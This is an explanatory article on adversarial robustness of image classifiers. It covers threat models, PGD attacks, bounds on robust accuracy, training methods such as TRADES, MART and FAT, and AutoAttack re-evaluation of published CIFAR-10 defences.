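# Why differently trained adversarial defences reach similar robustness under strong attacks

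## What robust accuracy measures

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, and someone who knows how a network works can usually make it give a wrong answer by changing the picture so slightly that a person would barely notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have proposed many adversarial defences, most of which train a network to withstand such changes.

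The defences differ in the loss they minimise (the number that measures how wrong the network is during training) and in why their designers expected an improvement, but many of them reach similar robustness. On the public leaderboard *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues re-test published networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Their results for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, include 53.42% for plain adversarial training with a well-chosen stopping point and 53.08% for TRADES, a method with a different loss and rationale. The gap is 34 of the 10,000 test images. The comparison is imperfect because the first network is twice as wide and the leaderboard's site, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists a very slightly smaller limit on the attacker for TRADES. Still, different methods score this closely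 often enough to need an explanation, which has to start with what the percentage measures.

### Threat models and the 8/255 limit

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the comparisons that matter here, the attacker wants any wrong answer rather than a particular one, and knows everything about the network, including its weights. The assumption of full knowledge comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the system's design.

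As for capabilities, the attacker may change the pixel values, but only within a limit ε. For an image x, the permitted images x′ form the set

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i }

This set is the ℓ∞ ball around x. The ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") distance between two images is the largest change to any single value, so the "ball" is really a cube. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks usually receive it divided by 255. A limit of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets a value of 120 move anywhere between 112 and 128. A value of 3 can move only between 0 and 11, because a valid image has no negative values. All 3,072 values may change at once, some up and others down.

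Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Croce and colleagues (2020), in the paper that introduced RobustBench, define robust accuracy as the share of test images for which the network gives the right class at every point in the permitted set. That set includes the unaltered image, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, but it can be much lower. The undefended network on the RobustBench leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

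Nobody can compute robust accuracy by checking every permitted version of each image. Even if values could move only in whole units, each mid-range value would have 17 options, and an image would have up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly by any method is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

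### Projected gradient descent, step by step

So researchers search the ball instead, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used PGD both to attack networks and to train them. The attacker needs a loss L that rises as the network's answer gets worse, commonly cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. The gradient of L with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which L changes as that value increases.

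PGD begins at a random point x⁽⁰⁾ in the ball and repeats one update:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π [ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ]

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry (+1 or −1), so every value moves by the full step size α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range.

In the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the attack can change each pixel value by at most ε = 8 and moves it by α = 2 at each step, in units of 1/255. A pixel value of 120 must therefore stay between 112 and 128. If the random start adds 7, the value becomes 127. The step uses only the sign of the gradient entry, so a positive entry of, say, 0.003 raises the value by 2 to 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. The attacker then recomputes the gradient, and the entry may have changed sign because the other 3,071 values have also moved.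 If it is now −0.0004, the value drops to 126, which is within the range. After the last step, the attacker shows the finished image to the network. If the network misclassifies it, the image no longer counts towards robust accuracy.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on that image, since anyone can run the altered image through the network and see the mistake. If the attack fails, the ball may still contain an adversarial example that the search missed.

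Write R for a network's true robust accuracy and R_A for its robust accuracy under some attack A. Every truly robust image survives A, and so do the images whose adversarial examples A fails to find. If M_A is the share of those missed images, then

R_A = R + M_A

and since M_A cannot be negative, R_A is an upper bound on R. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, make the same point in terms of loss. They call the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss that an attack achieves the model's "obscurity" to that attack. In ordinary machine learning a test set gives an unbiased estimate of the error. Here the estimate errs in one direction only, and it flatters the defence.

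When two networks face the same attack, the difference between their scores is the difference in R plus the difference in M_A. Suppose both networks are truly robust on 50% of images. If the attack misses 2% of images on one and 9% on the other, the scores are 52% and 59%, and the second defence looks like a large advance. Unequal misses can also hide a real improvement. If the true values are 55% and 50%, and the attack misses 1% and 6%, both networks score 56%. A weak attack does not affect the ranking if it misses equally often on both networks, but nobody knows in advance whether it will, and defences change the properties of the network that attacks depend on.

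Uesato and colleagues report an extreme case in which stronger attacks reversed the ranking of two defences. Under the original style of evaluation, PixelDefend, which cleans up the image with a generative model before classifying it, scored 75% on CIFAR-10, against 47% for adversarial training. Stronger attacks reduced PixelDefend's score to below 10% but left adversarial training at just under 47%.

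Smaller effects of the same kind appear within a single sound defence. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with clean accuracy of 87.3%. It scored 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. RobustBench lists 44.04% under AutoAttack for their model, but with clean accuracy of 87.14%, so the weights may not be identical. The scores vary by about 12 points with no meaningful change in the network, far more than the differences between many published methods.

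### What makes an attack stronger

Here, a stronger attack is one that misses fewer of the adversarial examples that exist within the same limit. Taking more steps makes an attack stronger up to a point, as the fall from 50.0% to 45.8% shows. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. They say that with a limit of 8/255, gradient-based attacks generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, although they also cite a case that needed a million.

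But convergence only means that one search has stopped improving. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence that used an ensemble of small networks and was tested at a perturbation limit of 0.01. PGD reduced its accuracy to 20% after 50 steps and 10% after 250. Further steps changed nothing, so the attack would have passed the doubling test. Three repeats of the attack then brought accuracy down to 7%. Finally, accuracy fell to 0% under a different kind of search, which starts from a distant misclassified image and moves towards the clean one along the boundary between right and wrong answers.

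Restarts help because PGD climbs towards a nearby peak of the loss, and another random starting point may lead to a higher one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues found that going from 40 to 100 steps with a single start lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%, while keeping 40 steps and using 20 starts lowered it to 90.4%. Doing both lowered it to 89.3%. Restarts mattered much more than extra steps for the CIFAR-10 defence in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). An outside tester who used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts got an accuracy of 52.9%, although an evaluation with 100 steps and no restarts had lowered it only from 57.4% to 57.2% and seemed to have converged. The tester used only 1,000 images, so sampling error of a point or two either way is likely. But AutoAttack gives 54.92% for the same method's model on RobustBench, which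 suggests that much of the drop is real.

The choice of loss can matter more than either. Cross-entropy has a weakness that its gradient makes plain. If zᵢ is the network's raw score (its logit) for class i, and pᵢ the probability computed from the scores, then

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

When the network is extremely confident, p_y is close to 1, all the other pᵢ are close to 0, and the whole expression shrinks towards zero. Now multiply every logit by 100. The network's decisions stay exactly as they were, and so do its adversarial examples. Yet a lead of 5 between the top two scores becomes a lead of 500, the runner-up's probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. (This is one form of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless to an attacker while its adversarial examples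 remain.)

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, avoid the problem with a loss based on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest wrong one. They divide that gap by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss. They also replace PGD's fixed step size with one that halves when progress stalls. Across 43 networks, with the same number of steps, the new step sizes lowered average robust accuracy under cross-entropy from 54.84% to 54.00%. Switching to the new loss as well lowered it to 48.53%. These results support Croce and Hein's conclusion that judging an attack by its number of iterations is misleading.

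Even with a good loss, an evaluation needs attacks that differ from one another. Running two near-copies of PGD adds little, but a second attack that fails on different images helps if an image counts as robust only when it survives every attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image count over quoting the accuracy under the single most successful attack. The attacker's use of computation also matters. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) criticises choosing starting points purely at random, which ignores the network under attack, and giving every image the same number of steps when some images are much harder to break than others.

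How far measured robust accuracy exceeds true robust accuracy depends on the network. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on a handful of images and found that the peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better than PGD. This has held up fairly well for their own network, where AutoAttack lowered accuracy by less than two further points. The conjecture fails badly for some other networks, and AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues report a network that scored 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% when they ran one of its four components, a random search that needs no gradients, from 30 starting points instead of one.

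### Attack strength and the size of the permitted change

Papers sometimes use "strength" to mean the perturbation limit ε. Mądry and colleagues do so in a plot of accuracy against "adversaries of different strength", where ε varies. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) plots separate curves for the perturbation budget and for attack strength, meaning the number of iterations.

Raising ε enlarges the ball, so the network has to be right at more points and its true robust accuracy R can only fall or stay level. Improving the attack at a fixed ε doesn't change R but lowers the measured accuracy M_A. If a network drops from 50% to 30% when ε doubles, both measurements may be accurate, but the same drop at a fixed ε means the first figure was too high. An attack that exceeds the stated ε doesn't refute the defence's claim, which covers only perturbations within that limit.

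Varying ε helps catch weak attacks. When pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. The attack must have been failing, because no network could achieve that accuracy against an effective one.

### Certified accuracy

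There is also a way to approach R from below. A certification method tries to prove, for a given image, that no permitted change alters the network's answer. One approach computes, layer by layer, a range that is guaranteed to contain every output the network could produce anywhere in the ball. If the lowest possible score for the correct class still beats the highest possible score for each of the others, the image is safe from every attack within the limit, including attacks that nobody has invented. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof, so

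certified accuracy ≤ R ≤ R_A

The ranges are usually too wide, and many images that are in fact robust get no proof. A network with 30% certified accuracy and 53% accuracy under attack could have a true robust accuracy anywhere between the two. Croce and colleagues warn that the lower bound is often far too pessimistic, especially when training did not involve certification. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that defences designed for proof could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation limits. RobustBench therefore ranks networks by upper bounds alone, on the grounds that these are typically much closer to the true value.

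## How the training methods differ and what they share

PGD can also supply training data. Adversarial training attacks the network's training images, trains the network to classify the attacked versions correctly, and repeats this thousands of times. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) count it among the few defences that still resisted attack after other researchers broke a series of others in 2018. Many later methods change only one part of this loop.

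### Standard adversarial training (PGD-AT)

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on unaltered images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss anywhere in its permitted set:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{x′ ∈ B(x, ε)} L(θ, x′, y) ]

E is the average over images and their labels. L is usually cross-entropy, which here is −log p_y(x′), where p_k(x′) is the probability of class k on the image x′. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training.

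If the highest cross-entropy loss in the ball around an image is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class has more than half the probability at every point in the ball, so no attack within the limit can succeed. But PGD may not find the highest loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove robustness.

On CIFAR-10, one training step of PGD-AT goes like this:

1. Make the attack. Take a small batch of training images, hold the weights fixed, and run PGD on each image from a random start. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps.
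2. Compute the loss. Pass the attacked images through the network and average −log p_y(x′), using the original labels.
3. Update the weights. Compute the gradient of that average with respect to θ, and move the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers it.

The network changes slightly after each batch, so the attack has to start afresh for the next one. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, because every image gets a new random start on the next pass through the data.

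The weight update treats x′ as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which x′ is the worst one. Mądry and colleagues justify this using Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at an exact maximiser is a valid direction for reducing the maximum. They acknowledge that the theorem's conditions don't strictly hold, since common network components make the loss non-smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum. They therefore rely mostly on the empirical finding that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training.

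PGD-AT is slow because each update needs K gradient computations for a K-step attack and one more for the weights, so it takes about K + 1 times as long as ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues put the training time of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network at about four days on one graphics processor. PGD-AT also needs a large network. When Mądry and colleagues applied it to small networks, they assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training worked on the same networks.

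### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

PGD-AT computes its loss only on attacked images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a loss with one term for the clean image and its label, and another for how far the attack shifts the prediction. In the form that later papers usually give, it reads

L_TRADES = −log p_y(x) + β · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

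The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The KL term is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. Zhang and colleagues expected the first term to keep clean accuracy high and the KL term to push the decision boundary (the border between regions where the network gives different answers) away from the images. They derived the two terms by splitting robust error into mistakes on clean images and correct answers on images too close to the boundary. They thought PGD-AT's loss might be a loose bound on the robust error and might not capture the trade-off between the two kinds of error.

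The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, controls that trade-off. In their tests on a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, increasing β from 0.1 to 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.53% to 44.68% to 50.64%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 87.01% to 81.72%. Later comparisons commonly use β = 6, one of the two values Zhang and colleagues chose for their main results.

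TRADES also changes the training attack. PGD-AT searches for the image with the highest loss on the true label, whereas TRADES searches for the image whose prediction differs most from the clean image's prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. The KL divergence is at its minimum at the clean image, so its gradient there is zero and PGD could not move. TRADES therefore starts from the clean image plus a tiny amount of random noise. It then runs ordinary PGD with a different loss, taking ten sign-gradient steps of size 0.007 within a limit of 0.031.

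Zhang and colleagues used TRADES to train WRN-34-10, a Wide ResNet with 34 layers and ten times the usual width, and reported 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Mądry's network scored 47.04% under the same attack. TRADES had lower clean accuracy, at 84.92% compared with 87.30% for Mądry's network.

### MART: extra attention to misclassified images

An adversarial example is normally made by altering an image that the network classifies correctly. During training, however, PGD-AT also attacks the many images that the network misclassifies before any alteration. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) tested whether these images affect robustness. They used PGD-AT to train a small network, which classified 87% of its training images correctly. They took the 13% it got wrong and an equally large group it got right, and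 retrained the network several times, each time handling one of the two groups differently.

Leaving the misclassified images unattacked during training lowered robust accuracy drastically, while leaving the correctly classified images unattacked lowered it only slightly. Weakening the attack on the misclassified images to a single step made almost no difference. Adding a KL term to the loss for misclassified images helped considerably, and more than adding it for correctly classified ones. Wang and colleagues concluded that the choice of loss matters much more than the choice of attack for misclassified images.

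Their method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), has the loss

L_MART = −log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max_{k≠y} pₖ(x′)) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · (1 − p_y(x))

The first term of the expression is the PGD-AT loss. The second is a margin term, which grows as the strongest wrong class gains probability. Wang and colleagues added it because they reasoned that the more complicated boundary around attacked images calls for a stronger classifier. The last term is the KL divergence from TRADES multiplied by 1 − p_y(x), the total probability that the network assigns to wrong classes on the clean image. This factor is close to 0 for an image that the network classifies correctly with confidence and close to 1 for one that it gets badly wrong. It replaces a yes-or-no test of whether the image is misclassified, because gradient descent can't optimise through such a test.

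The reasoning behind the last term is that when the network misclassifies even the clean image, the correct label may be too hard a target for the attacked one, and a stable prediction is easier to learn. Training uses the same ten-step attack as PGD-AT. Wang and colleagues set λ to 5 or 6.

The MART paper also reports tests on WRN-34-10, using for each attack the saved weights that scored highest. Under 20-step PGD, PGD-AT scored 52.68%, TRADES 56.40% and MART 58.56%. When PGD instead used Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares the correct class's score with the highest wrong one, the scores fell to 50.73%, 51.98% and 54.58%. TRADES's lead over PGD-AT shrank from 3.7 points to 1.3, and MART's from 5.9 to 3.9.

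### Friendly adversarial training: stopping the attack early

MART changes only the loss, whereas Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020; not the TRADES team) change only the attack in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. They argue that the last steps of PGD can push an image deep into another class's region, where it mixes with that class's own images. The network then struggles to fit both, which lowers clean accuracy.

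Friendly adversarial training (FAT) uses milder examples. It aims for the image with the lowest loss, instead of the highest, among the permitted images that the network misclassifies by at least some margin. In practice, the algorithm runs PGD and checks the prediction before each step. Once the network misclassifies the image, PGD takes up to τ more steps and stops. Suppose PGD has ten steps and the network first misclassifies the image after the third. With τ = 0, training uses the image from step three, and with τ = 2, the image from step five. With τ = 10, the method is identical to PGD-AT. If the network never misclassifies the image, PGD runs all ten steps. The outer loss is still −log p_y(x′).

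Zhang and colleagues expected FAT to give higher clean accuracy with competitive robustness. They also expected training to need less computation and to progress naturally from easy to hard examples, because a more robust network takes more steps to fool. Their results roughly fit. On WRN-32-10, FAT had 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% under 20-step PGD, compared with published figures of 87.30% and 45.80% for PGD-AT. Stopping the TRADES attack early raised clean accuracy from 84.92% to 86.60% but lowered robust accuracy from 56.61% to 55.98%. At the usual perturbation limit, FAT therefore mainly improves clean accuracy, although training at a limit of 16/255 raised robust accuracy on WRN-32-10 to 49.86%.

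FAT is in some tension with the experiment behind MART. The published algorithm starts from the unaltered image, so when τ = 0 it doesn't attack images that the network already misclassifies. Similar treatment greatly reduced robustness in Wang and colleagues' test, although they fixed the group of images in advance and FAT decides afresh each time. Consistent with that result, Zhang and colleagues found that τ = 0 gave lower robust accuracy than τ = 1.

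*Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) groups MART, FAT and GAIRAT as methods that give training images unequal roles. GAIRAT weights each image's loss by an estimate of how close the image is to the decision boundary. *MMA Training* instead chooses a separate ε, the size of the permitted change, for each image.

### Free and single-step training

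Shafahi and colleagues developed Free training to get the robustness of PGD-AT with less computation. The backward pass that computes gradients for the weights can also compute the gradient with respect to the image, with almost no extra computation. Free training keeps a perturbation δ and passes x + δ through the network. After each backward pass, it updates the weights to lower the loss and δ to raise it. It moves each entry of δ by the full ε and clips the result to the permitted range. It repeats this m times on the same batch and carries δ over to the next one. It makes m times fewer passes through the data to keep the total number of updates constant.

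In Free training, the attack is always slightly out of date, because each δ was computed with weights that have since changed. This seems to do little harm. With m = 8, Free training took 785 minutes and scored 46.82% under 20-step PGD, while PGD-AT took 5,418 minutes and scored 45.84%. Free training's clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 85.96% compared with 87.25%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) treats Free training as another implementation of the min-max objective and calls the resulting networks "AT" models.

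The cheapest attack is a single step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Mądry and colleagues found that training on such examples at this limit gave no robustness to PGD, because the network overfitted to a narrow set of perturbations. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that a random start largely solves the problem. They draw δ uniformly from the permitted range, take one step of size α and clip the result. Each update needs two gradient computations, compared with eight for seven-step PGD-AT. With α = 10/255, the network scored 46.06% under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Without the random start (and with α = 8/255), it scored 0.00%. A step of 16/255 also gave 0.00% despite the random start, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting.

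Wong and colleagues describe the method as being as effective as PGD-AT, but their own results only partly support this. The 46.06% matches the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues published. But when Wong and colleagues trained a network with seven-step PGD, using the same general techniques for fast training, it scored 50.69%. Single-step training took 12 minutes instead of 69, but scored more than four points lower. Both faster methods are still used as baselines, for example in *SORA* (2026).

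### Methods that change the data

Another family of methods leaves the loss and the attack largely unchanged and gives the network more to learn from, for example through pre-training. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* starts adversarial training on CIFAR-10 from a network already trained on a larger image collection. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm for TRADES can start from either random or pre-trained weights, with no other change.

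The other way is to add unlabelled images. As Wang and colleagues describe it, robust self-training (RST) first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and uses it to guess labels for the rest. It then applies the TRADES loss to both sets. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the objective as a sum weighted by 1 − λ for the labelled images and λ for the unlabelled ones (a different λ from MART's). TRADES suits this method because its KL term doesn't involve the label. A similar method, UAT++, uses the same guessed labels but adds the KL term to cross-entropy on the attacked image. Wang and colleagues also extended MART to unlabelled data, using 100,000 or 500,000 extra images from a large web collection.

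RST and TRADES use the same loss, so if RST scores higher, the new images are the obvious explanation. A ranking that lists the two only as different defences doesn't show this.

Many methods can also be combined. FAT has versions for TRADES and MART. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) averages a base loss, such as MART's, over two randomly transformed copies of each image and adds a penalty when the predictions for the two copies differ. Adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its input during training, can likewise be added to other methods.

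### One image under three losses

Take a photograph of a cat. On the clean image the network gives probability 0.70 to "cat" and 0.20 to "dog", with the remaining 0.10 spread evenly over the other eight classes. On the attacked image it gives 0.30 to "cat", 0.60 to "dog" and 0.10 to the rest. Let β and λ both be 6, and use the same attacked image throughout, although TRADES would search for a slightly different one. The KL divergence is

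0.70 log(0.70/0.30) + 0.20 log(0.20/0.60) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.10) = 0.593 − 0.220 + 0 = 0.373

and the three losses, with natural logarithms, are

PGD-AT: −log 0.30 = 1.20

TRADES: −log 0.70 + 6 × 0.373 = 0.36 + 2.24 = 2.60

MART: −log 0.30 − log(1 − 0.60) + 6 × 0.373 × (1 − 0.70) = 1.20 + 0.92 + 0.67 = 2.79

The KL term makes up 86% of the TRADES loss but only 24% of the MART loss. Most of the MART loss comes from the two terms for the attacked image and its label.

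The totals matter less than the direction in which each loss pushes the network. Differentiating with respect to the network's raw scores on the attacked image gives these slopes:

| Loss | Slope for "cat" | Slope for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | −0.70 | +0.60 |
| TRADES | −2.40 | +2.40 |
| MART | −1.87 | +1.92 |

Gradient descent moves each score against its slope, so training with any of the three losses raises the "cat" score and lowers the "dog" score on the attacked image, in nearly the same proportion. The losses differ mostly in how much they change the scores.

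PGD-AT and TRADES differ more on the clean image, for which PGD-AT has no loss term. In TRADES, the cross-entropy term has a slope of −0.30 for "cat", but the KL term has a slope of +1.99, because making the clean prediction less confident also brings it closer to the adversarial one. The net effect is to push the clean prediction away from the right answer. This is only one image, and the same weights produce both predictions, so the actual update has to balance the pushes on both. But it shows how a large β can reduce clean accuracy.

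MART's weight has less effect than its description suggests, at least for some images. Suppose the network already misclassifies the clean cat, with 0.20 for "cat" and 0.70 for "dog", and the attack shifts these to 0.05 and 0.85. The weight 1 − p_y(x) is now 0.80, up from 0.30 when the network classified the clean image correctly, but the KL divergence falls from 0.373 to 0.141, so the weighted term barely changes, from 0.67 to 0.68. MART's total loss still doubles, to 5.57, almost entirely because of the other two terms. The TRADES total is 2.46, and most of it now comes from the clean cross-entropy, which is 1.61.

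At the other extreme, as p_y(x) approaches 1, the losses nearly coincide. The KL divergence approaches −log p_y(x′), which is the PGD-AT loss. The TRADES loss therefore becomes the PGD-AT loss multiplied by β, and its attack has the same objective. MART's last term vanishes, leaving the PGD-AT loss plus the margin term. Adversarially trained networks are often less confident than this, so the limit applies to only some of the training images.

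### What varies and what is usually common

| Part of training | Usually common | Methods that vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Outer loss | Cross-entropy on the attacked image, at least in part | TRADES: clean cross-entropy plus KL. MART: adds a margin term and a weighted KL term |
| Weighting of images | Equal | MART: more KL weight on misclassified images. GAIRAT: weight depends on closeness to the boundary |
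| Attack budget | ℓ∞ ball of about 8/255 | MMA: a separate limit for each image. FAT: sometimes trains at 16/255 |
| Inner attack | PGD with seven or ten steps | TRADES: maximises KL. FAT: stops early. Free: reuses the weight-update pass. FGSM: one step |
| Network | ResNet-18 or a Wide ResNet | Mostly a choice of the experimenter |
| Data | The 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images | RST and UAT++: add unlabelled images. Pre-training: starts from another dataset |

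The methods' published code differs more than the middle column shows. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* compares the TRADES code with a 2020 version of PGD-AT by Rice and colleagues. Weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights, is 0.0002 in TRADES and 0.0005 in PGD-AT. The two also start the attack from different kinds of random noise and run the network's normalisation layers in different modes while generating it. Comparing the two published networks therefore also compares these choices, which are not part of the idea behind either method.

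Because the methods have so much in common, it is reasonable to hypothesise that the shared parts largely determine robust accuracy and that the choice of loss adds little. The overlap doesn't prove this, and there is some evidence against it. When Wang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of MART's loss one at a time, robust accuracy dropped substantially. However, they measured those drops with 20-step PGD, a longer version of the attack used in training. If the hypothesis is right, the gaps between losses should mostly close once the networks are trained with the same settings and tested with the same stronger attacks, and changes to the data or network size should matter much more.

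## Re-testing published models with the same attacks

When each research team chooses how to attack its own defence, a higher score may reflect a better defence or a weaker attack. To compare defences under the same attacks, Croce and Hein (2020) ran a fixed set, AutoAttack, on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, without tuning it to any of them.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which works like PGD but adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, or 16/255 at the usual limit, which is enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. The large early steps explore the ball, and the smaller later ones search the best region more closely. Each update also uses momentum, adding 75% of the new step to 25% of the previous change, and then projects the result back into the ball.

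In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD reviews the step size after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The last review left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the search returns to the image with the highest loss so far. For example, if only 15 of the first 22 steps (68%) raised the loss, the step size drops to 8/255.

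The two versions of Auto-PGD differ in the loss they maximise. One uses cross-entropy. The other uses Croce and Hein's rescaling-proof loss, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss,

DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is negative while the network is right and positive once it is wrong.

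A network with three classes shows the effect of rescaling in numbers. Let the logits be (2, 1, 0), with the first class correct, and then multiply them all by 100:

| | Logits (2, 1, 0) | Logits (200, 100, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.665 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Cross-entropy slope for each logit | −0.335, +0.245, +0.090 | −4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, +4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, +10⁻⁸⁷ |
| DLR loss | −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5 | −(200 − 100)/(200 − 0) = −0.5 |

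The 32-bit arithmetic that networks normally use can barely represent cross-entropy slopes this small, but the DLR loss remains useful. Its slopes for the original logits are −0.25, +0.50 and −0.25, so the attack raises the runner-up and lowers the correct class. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes these slopes 100 times smaller, but each logit then responds 100 times as strongly to a change in the image, so the two effects cancel.

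Croce and Hein found this problem in a network from the 2019 paper *Controlling Neural Level Sets*. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD effective again. On the full test set, Auto-PGD lowered the network's accuracy from 81.30% to only 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss, but to 41.16% with the DLR loss.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss to push the score of one chosen wrong class above that of the correct class. On CIFAR-10 it targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn. Targeting lowered the TRADES network's robust accuracy by about one point, from 54.04% to 53.10%, and that of the network from *MMA Training* by 8.5 points, from 50.26% to 41.74%.

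The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the network's classification. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current image, and moves the image towards that boundary. FAB succeeds if the change it finds is within the limit. The last attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It alters random square patches of the image, checks the network's scores, and keeps an alteration only if it brings the network closer to misclassifying the image. It makes up to 5,000 attempts per image.

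An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining the attacks lowers measured robustness more for some networks than for others. For TRADES, robust accuracy was 55.28% under cross-entropy, 53.10% under DLR, 53.45% under FAB and 59.43% under Square. Under all four together it was 53.08%, two images fewer than under DLR alone. For a network from *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019), the separate figures, in the same order, were 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%, and the combined figure was 29.35%. DLR and FAB had similar success rates on that network but broke partly different images.

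The mixture also guards against the complete failure of one attack. FAB found no adversarial examples for a network whose gradients were unhelpful, while Square Attack cut the same network's accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. The DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks on any network. The cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59.

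### The 2020 results

Croce and Hein's main comparison covers 49 networks that always give the same answer for the same image. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. Its designers had tested it unusually thoroughly, using PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts. Croce and Hein also tested nine networks with random components. All nine scored below their published figures, seven by more than 10 points.

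The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results. The published figures come from different attacks, and some papers used only part of the test set. Local linearisation adds a penalty when the loss is too curved within the ball. The last three methods change how training generates or uses attacked images.

| Method | Published | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | AutoAttack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
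| PGD-AT with early stopping | 58% | 57.00% | 53.42% | −4.58 |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.08% | −3.35 |
| Local linearisation | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.84% | +0.03 |
| MMA | 47.18% | 50.12% | 41.44% | −5.74 |
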